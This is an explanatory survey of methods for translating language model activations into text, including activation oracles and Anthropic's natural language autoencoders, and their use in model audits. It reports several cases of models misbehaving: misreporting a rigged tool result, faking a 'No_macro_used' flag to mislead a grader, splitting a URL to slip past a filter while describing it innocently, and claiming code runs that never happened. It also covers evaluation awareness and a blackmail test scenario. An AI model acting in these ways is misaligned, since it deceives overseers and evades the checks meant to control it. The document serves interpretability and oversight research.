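One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and a copy trained with LatentQA as the verbaliser. For comparison, an ordinary copy received the text and the question but no activations.

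They also trained another copy on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. Given the activations of every token in a new text, it reproduced the text almost word for word. The ordinary Llama then answered the questions from these reconstructions.

| Fact to supply | Verbaliser, from activations | Llama, from the text | Llama, from the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
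| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a dish | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though its answer counted as correct if any of many attempts was right. When Ministral-8B replaced Llama, the verbaliser averaged 0.61 and the text-only model averaged 0.68.

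The verbaliser must have read something from the activations, because it had no other access to the text. But it could have scored just as well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The reconstructions were less useful to a Llama with LatentQA training, which averaged 0.54 over the six categories.

An explainer from another family would be a useful check, because its knowledge has different gaps. Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six categories. On a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin. The Llama verbaliser gave the Balearic Islands, which is also wrong but does appear in the text. Ministral did adequately on questions like those in its training, and the researchers do not rule out that better training would help. Its poor scores are consistent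 with an earlier finding by Belinda Li's group that unrelated explainers have trouble interpreting activations in the target's coordinates.

### PersonaQA and Mohammad Aziz

A better test uses facts that the target has learned and the explainer has not. Millicent Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 made-up people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite sport. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned a Llama target on these texts, which the explainer never saw.

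One of the people is Mohammad Aziz, who comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The target reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser receives the target's activations and has to complete a sentence about his country of origin. The correct answer is "Pakistan", which anyone could guess from the name. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on biographies in which Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In a third, they made everything up, so a person called Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

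| Version | Example | Country, verbaliser | Country, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible attributes | Aziz, Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled attributes | Aziz, France | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented attributes | Brixuna, Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the verbaliser read the target trained on shuffled attributes, it gave the country from the plausible version 94% of the time. For Aziz, that country is "Pakistan", but the target had learned "France". The verbaliser evidently recovered the name, or something close to it, and guessed the rest.

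The target had learned the invented facts, since it gave the right country for 86% of the people when asked directly. But reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not require recalling a country, so the target may hardly have done so. On a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one attribute from an activation. It was right for 18% to 38% of new people, depending on the attribute, so the activations contained some of the information, but perhaps not much. The verbaliser's scores of zero are therefore weaker evidence against it, but it still should not have answered "Pakistan" if it found no country in the activations.

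Next, the researchers taught the explainer facts about part of this larger set before giving it LatentQA training. It then answered correctly for 15% to 33% of the people it had not seen. This is weak evidence that it had learned to read the target, because it also gave answers matching the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time when it read an ordinary Llama that had never learned any of them. A faithful explainer would have scored zero on that Llama. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of values, but the explainer got that list from its own training, not from the target.

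### Activation Oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, argued that wider training makes verbalisers much better at reading activations. An activation oracle is a verbaliser that they train to answer any question about a model's activations. Their training mixture has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about the target's instructions, from LatentQA
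- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives

The third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they want. Adding it improved most results in a comparison where each mixture had 400,000 examples.

Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activation enters the explainer. When they replaced a placeholder's activation outright, as LatentQA does, activations at those positions grew up to 100,000-fold during training. They therefore add the target's activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's own activation $h_i$, after scaling it to the same length:

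$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 50, the method divides $v_i$ by 5 before adding it. This keeps its direction and prevents an unusually large activation from overwhelming the prompt.

The choice of models is the part of the design that matters most for PersonaQA's challenge. Karvonen and colleagues train the oracle on the original model, then use it to read copies that were later fine-tuned on a secret. The oracle shares the target's coordinates but was not trained on the secret.

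The secret-word test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on activations, so the oracle could hardly have succeeded this often by reconstructing the prompt or using its own knowledge.

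In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, against 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction was in the prompt, and an oracle that recovered the encoded text might have been able to decode it itself. Prompting the model to continue from "The secret is" also worked better than the oracle on this test.

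The original PersonaQA was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people and shuffled attributes. Accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the wider mixture made no clear difference there. The targets answered over 80% of direct questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations do not represent the facts robustly.

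These results show that an oracle can report something only the target has learned. But the oracles for open-weight models gave wrong answers on PersonaQA about 86% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

### An oracle that shares the secret

Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from a version of the model without the secret. An auditor may not have such a version, particularly if the behaviour arose gradually or early in training.

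Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. For models trained only to give hints, oracles trained on a model hiding the same word recovered it just 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 94% for an oracle from the original Qwen. The word was still detectable inside the same-word oracles, so they had received the information but learned not to report it. For models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

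Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in small OLMo models with a fixation on either Italian food or submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model consistently missed that fixation in related models, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built on a neutral model did.

Their explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in all its training activations. If every activation contains a preference for Italian food but the correct answers are always about the prompt's content, mentioning food only makes the answers worse. This may also explain why the PersonaQA explainer reported its extra facts while these oracles suppressed theirs. The PersonaQA explainer learned its facts from ordinary text, and a name could prompt it to recall them.

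An explainer's knowledge can therefore lead it to credit the target with facts that only the explainer knows, or to overlook a trait that both models have.

### Text inversion, vague answers and inventions

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three remaining problems. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found them a few months earlier when they tried oracles on more ordinary tasks. The first is text inversion, where the oracle recovers nearby text from the activations and answers from that. The oracle's training encourages this, because 600,000 of the million examples reward predicting nearby words.

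In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-32B was about to change course in its written reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases where a language model could infer the answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% were left, or roughly 100 out of 2,300.

The second problem is vagueness. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of answers on a varied set of problems as generic. One example is the claim that the model is uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any mathematics problem. The third problem is hallucination, or confabulation. While Qwen worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer was that Qwen was considering the letters of "BANANA".

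Bauer and colleagues reduced all three problems but did not solve them. Their largest improvement came from replacing LatentQA's questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. It chose questions that the text of the first part did not answer but that the model's activations on that text plausibly could. Together with further changes, this raised the oracle's average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still found frequent hallucinations.

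They also briefly tried a stricter text-only baseline, a model trained the same way as the oracle but given all the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result holds up, a company monitoring its own model would gain little from using an oracle instead of a model trained to read the text. An oracle could still help if the target has learned something the text-reading model has not.

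Repeating a question can at least identify unstable answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five confidence measures on the same kind of task. For free-text answers, agreement over twenty samples best matched how often the oracle was right.

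A verbaliser that itself associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan might well output "Pakistan" ten times out of ten, so agreement among its answers does not show whether they came from the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's.

### Controls that separate the two sources

The simplest control is to run the oracle without activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Qwen models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine attempts are too few to show that the activations hurt performance, but there is no sign that they helped. The oracle was also a Qwen model and had already learned the censored facts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control as a standard check,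 along with tasks on which text inversion cannot help.

Removing the activations does not detect the paella problem, in which the oracle gets the topic from the activation but supplies the fact from its own knowledge. Detecting it requires a comparison model that is given the input text instead of the activations, as in the first experiment by Millicent Li and colleagues. If that model does equally well, a correct answer is no evidence that the oracle got anything from the activation beyond what was in the text.

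Another control keeps the words the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary fact missing, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning and gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases. If the oracle read the model's state, its answers should have differed between the two versions. But it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it said information was missing for 59% of the complete puzzles. The oracle may have missed the gap because Qwen's activations at those phrases hardly reflected it. Bauer and colleagues include a test of this type in their collection and report a substantial improvement on it.

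Secrets that only the target knows give the clearest evidence, as long as researchers also count false alarms. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related type of verbaliser on models with different secret words and counted how often it mentioned each word when describing a model with a different one. These false alarms were rare for most words. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secret words, so its appearance in a description of the "book" model is weak evidence that the verbaliser detected the secret.

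Failures need a control as well, because an oracle may have the information but respond badly to the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an oracle activations that included the words in which a model had already committed to its answer. The oracle got 2 of 16 right when asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". Guessing between two options would give about eight, so even the better result is not strong. But an auditor who asked only the open question might have concluded that the activations contained no answer. Bauer and colleagues found a similar problem in a test for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The original oracle was right only half the time because it usually answered "No", but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups fairly well, with a score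 of 0.83 where 0.5 is chance.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which lets readers see the text that an oracle recovers. The method first reconstructs the source text from an activation. A separate, frozen model then answers questions about the reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains "paella" but no country, a reader can see that "Spain" in the answer came from the second model. However, the method aims to recover the input, so it is less suited to finding what the target added.

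Even a correct answer that passes these controls may go beyond what the target has inferred. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the research by Karvonen and colleagues, gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine these clues and report "Irish" as if the target had concluded it. Because every clue would have come from the target's activations, a text-only baseline or a count of false alarms might not expose the mistake. To test whether the target itself has drawn the conclusion, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the target treats the user differently.

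## Copies of Claude translate Claude's activations into text

Activation oracles learn from questions that researchers can already answer, such as what the target's instructions were. Researchers can't write such questions about a state they don't suspect the target is in. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that doesn't need these questions. The verbaliser, which describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that description, both start as copies of the target. They train together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Anthropic had already used the method in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so there is some evidence of how it performs on models whose faults nobody planted.

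### From an activation to text and back

For the main Claude experiments, the researchers took activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the target and scaled each one to length 1. The verbaliser receives a prompt to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages totalling fewer than 500 tokens.

The reconstructor has no layers above the one that supplied the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant term converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor, $h$ an activation and $z$ a description of it, training minimises the reconstruction loss

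$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right],$$

which is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}.$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$, regardless of the description. If that error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. The other 30% of the variation was not reconstructed, either because the description left out the information or because the reconstructor could not use it.

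Neither formula rewards a description for being readable or true. Gibberish would score as well as a clear paragraph if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### Training on summaries, then on reconstruction

The researchers addressed this problem with a warm start on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut passages of text at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Opus 4.5 write about the text up to there. The prompt asked for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, and for what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote that the rest of the dynasty's name had to follow, and that the passage was a formal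 chronicle about to describe a cabinet meeting.

The verbaliser then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what another Claude model computes, and the verbaliser is first trained to describe activations according to those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt is leading and that it introduces biases they did not study carefully. They used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, where Opus 4.5 might have speculated about the assistant's intentions.

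In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser gets a reward of $-\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$ for each description it writes. In the version for open-weight models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares them. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time, and a penalty on drift in the verbaliser's output helps keep the text readable.

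Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Training the NLA for Google's Gemma-3-27B from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Anthropic has made that NLA public, along with one for Llama-3.3-70B.

The descriptions also became more informative during training. The researchers ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, and three Claude NLAs improved on them, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the input text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests cannot show that a verbaliser finds anything a reader of the text would miss. The audits are better evidence on that point.

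### Findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. In one case, the verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

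They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language that the model eventually used long before the switch, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some foreign-language training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

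This is the most independent check in the study, because the verbaliser did not influence the training data. Retraining without the faulty examples would have been a stronger test, since finding them shows only that a suitable cause existed. The check also doesn't establish how early the target began to represent Russian, because a verbaliser that started from a version of Claude with the same faulty training might itself infer a language from faint cues. Still, the researchers found the specific fault in the data that the descriptions had pointed them to.

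Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that an activation oracle would have helped as much. Nobody would have thought to ask whether the model had inferred that the user was Russian, and if someone had, the oracle might have answered yes only because the question suggested it.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, which the researchers took to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

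They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model was still reading the problem, had more influence on the final answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. The graphs do not involve the verbaliser, and they show which earlier tokens the model drew on, which a description of one activation cannot. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but only the descriptions provide evidence on whether the model registered the answer as deceptive.

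The example from Claude Mythos Preview has the same gap. It comes from Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for that model, the report on testing that accompanies a release. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True". The descriptions presented this variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned such a trick.

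Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false. The motive is harder to establish because the variable is at the top of the script, so the model may have written it before it broke the rule.

### Changing the target by editing a description

The researchers also tested descriptions by changing them and seeing whether the target's behaviour changed to match. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already contained that word, much as Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes in advance. The researchers rewrote the description, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the difference between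 the two gave a direction in which to push the target:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

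The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 had planned to write "rabbit", because pushing an activation towards "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned.

An experiment with rewards largely avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the descriptions of its activations included the reward for even numbers. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, and pushed that activation in the resulting direction. This made odd answers more common, and the effect was larger than with a random direction.

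The edit did not itself insert the answer the researchers hoped for, so it probably worked by changing how the model interpreted the formula. But the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the result through Anthropic's public interface.

### Measuring whether Claude suspects a test

A safety test is a poor guide to real use if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning did not mention a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

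There is no record of whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how likely it was to suspect one and checked whether their measurements moved in the same direction.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, had the verbaliser describe the activations, and had a grader decide whether each description referred to a test. If at least one did, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This confirms only that the grader read the descriptions correctly, so the descriptions could still be wrong about Claude.

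The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The model counted as aware in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%, so a rate of 6% on an evaluation would not clearly differ from the rate in ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic reports much higher rates on some evaluations, including 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for conversations on Claude.ai.

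The researchers next steered Claude using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to Claude's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

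The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts do not rule out that a verbaliser might recover the gist of an exam question from the activation and then infer for itself that it is an exam question, just as another verbaliser in the PersonaQA experiments guessed Mohammad Aziz's country from his name. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name, and a copy of Claude may be able to identify that benchmark as well as the target can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that a verbaliser is less prone to such inferences because it receives only one activation at a time, but they call this speculation.

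Steering is better evidence because the researchers changed the activations but not the prompts. It shows that the verbaliser can detect a direction connected with testing when the researchers add one. The text may still play some part, since a steered model also writes different responses.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Moving in the expected direction is not the same as being calibrated. A calibrated measure would give 20% when the model thought it 20% likely that it was in a test, and nothing in the three manipulations shows this. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary choice, the number of tokens. Suppose that one description in a thousand mentions a test, and that these mentions are independent of one another. With 50 tokens per transcript, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

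$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%,$$

while with 300 tokens it is 26%, although the model is exactly the same.

The measure can also miss suspicion that the model openly expresses. On the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the share of transcripts in which Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. Such a remark is a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of tokens will often miss it. But sampling cannot fully explain the gap, because descriptions of tokens right beside the remark did not mention a test either.

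Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing different models requires more caution than comparing results within one model, because each model has its own verbaliser, and a better verbaliser could make its model look more suspicious.

### Use in later audits

The method soon became a regular part of Anthropic's testing. In February 2026, the system card for Opus 4.6 listed activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features among the interpretability tools that Anthropic was trying out. By late May, Anthropic was using a Claude investigator with interpretability tools to go through transcripts, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes. In June, the NLA became the investigator's main tool, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with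 different safeguards. The July audit of Opus 5 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026) and the September audit of Mythos 5.1 also used an investigator with an NLA.

For Mythos 5, probes on the activations scanned training transcripts for signs of dishonesty and other problems. The Claude investigator then used the NLA on the worst cases to look for places where the activations didn't match the model's words. In one behavioural test, the model was not allowed to access the internet directly, and a filter had rejected a web address. The model split the address into fragments to get past the filter, but its written reasoning described this as a check of whether the network was reachable. The NLA's description at those tokens was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case, the model stopped early in a search that was supposed to be exhaustive. The descriptions mentioned a token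 budget running out, though a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining.

The command with the split address appears in the transcript, but no similar record confirms the worry about the budget. The investigator looked for discrepancies in transcripts that were already suspicious, so its findings are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Anthropic says it does not treat the descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. A description may show that the model associates its situation with a concept without showing that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

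Anthropic checked a finding about graders more thoroughly. In some of the coding environments used for training, another model grades part of the work, and the NLA often indicated that Mythos 5 was taking a grader into account without saying so. Probes based on pairs of prompts, one mentioning a grade and one not, gave higher readings on the transcripts that the NLA had flagged. SAEs did not yield a usable measurement. When the researchers suppressed the grader-related directions, the model earned less reward and became less likely to advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. This result doesn't depend on the verbaliser, but it comes from a version of Mythos 5 that differs somewhat from the released one.

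The measurements of evaluation awareness agreed less well. Anthropic applied the NLA to 300 tokens per transcript and this time reported the share of tokens at which the description mentioned a test. It also ran probes on the same tokens and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been an evaluation. All three measures were higher for audits than for real coding sessions, and higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. On audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave readings similar to those for the real sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question gave much higher ones. Anthropic does not know whether the three methods detect different kinds of awareness or whether some of them are faulty, so an auditor has no basis yet for treating the NLA's figure as the true one.

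In November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also reported how often the readouts connect the model's suspicion to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts show such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

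cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a fair one. A readout that mentions a test just as the model makes a choice doesn't show that the model would otherwise have chosen differently. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness, including one for behaving differently under observation. Suppressing that one made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, while the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

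### Whether the verbaliser would expose a dishonest target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the verbaliser to asking Claude whether it suspected a test, which would take far fewer resources. The question could prompt Claude to think about the matter and reach a conclusion it had not already reached, and a dishonest model might lie. They suggest that the verbaliser may report honestly even when the target model would not, because its training rewards it for capturing as much of the activation as it can.

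Some later cases fit this suggestion. Mythos 5 once described an image in detail although the conversation contained only a placeholder, and the verbaliser repeatedly described the model as fabricating. An early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed that one strategy for a computer game had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model quotes the verbaliser's description that it "never actually ran it in the session". The transcripts confirm that both claims were false, so each verbaliser correctly contradicted the model it was copied from.

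Neither model was trying to evade a verbaliser, though. The verbaliser may also have combined two facts, that there was no image and that the target was describing one, into a conclusion the target had not drawn. A test on a Claude model that had learned to conceal an objective comes closer to the case that matters. In that test, an auditing agent with an NLA sometimes uncovered the objective.

The argument from training also has weaknesses. The reward depends on how much of the activation a description accounts for, not on how much the description matters to an auditor. In the example with an FVE of 0.70, the error was 0.15. If the verbaliser left out a suspicion that accounted for only 0.002 of squared error, the error would rise to 0.152 and the FVE would fall to 0.696. Training therefore penalises the omission, but only slightly, and an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves plenty of room for omissions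 of this size. In addition, about 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs was ordinary text, not conversations with an assistant, so the target would rarely have had anything to hide.

A goal that is always active is a worse problem. If it adds the same vector to every activation, it shifts the average, and the constant term in the reconstructor can reproduce that shift without the description. Mentioning the goal then doesn't improve the reconstruction. Fornasiere and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their oracles missed the fixation on Italian food.

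The suggestion is therefore more plausible for a state that comes and goes and strongly affects the activations, such as making up an answer, than for a permanent background goal. Using an older model from the same family as the verbaliser might help with permanent goals. Anthropic typically starts its Claude NLAs from early snapshots of a model, and these NLAs seem to work on later versions as well, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Even a snapshot from before the model acquired a hidden goal would have to train on some activations that do not contain the goal. Bersia and Gaintseva compared oracles built with and without the target's secret, and the same comparison for NLAs would test the suggestion directly.

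## Whether rebuilding an activation from its explanation shows the explanation is true

The NLA's training score is appealing because nobody has to know in advance what an activation contains. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description alone, the description must carry information about that activation.

Tests on an open model confirm that the descriptions are specific to their activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a publicly released NLA to describe activations from 40 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reconstructor then tried to rebuild each activation from its own description and from the descriptions of eight others. The activation's own description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons.

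A description can carry information without being true. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "odd" whenever the activation represented an even number, and "even" for an odd one. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be as high as with correct labels. Only the warm start and the penalty on drift keep the words near their normal meanings; the reconstruction loss does not.

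Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related argument about claims of purpose. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. These words alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without changing the score. Such a claim can sometimes affect the reconstruction, as changing "reward" to "penalty" did for Opus 4.6, but the score still depends on how much closer the description's wording brings the rebuilt activation to the original, whether or not the description is true.

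### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims that the text could confirm or refute, and judged each one. The text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that the passage did not mention.

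The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose, so better reconstruction did not bring more accurate descriptions.

Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same model family as the target, both NLA modules and the model that wrote the warm-start summaries. This matters less than it did when GPT-4 scored its own explanations, because Haiku could check claims against the source text, though it sometimes misjudged them. The larger limitation is that the figures cover only claims about the input text, not claims about what Claude was thinking.

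*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also found many unsupported claims, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an unrelated model, to check the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Yet DeepSeek could use the same kind of description to pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

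Some of those unsupported claims may be right about the activation. For example, if a description mentions "rabbit" before the model has written the word, the text so far doesn't support it, but it may correctly report what the model is about to write. The percentages therefore don't measure how often claims about the model are wrong.

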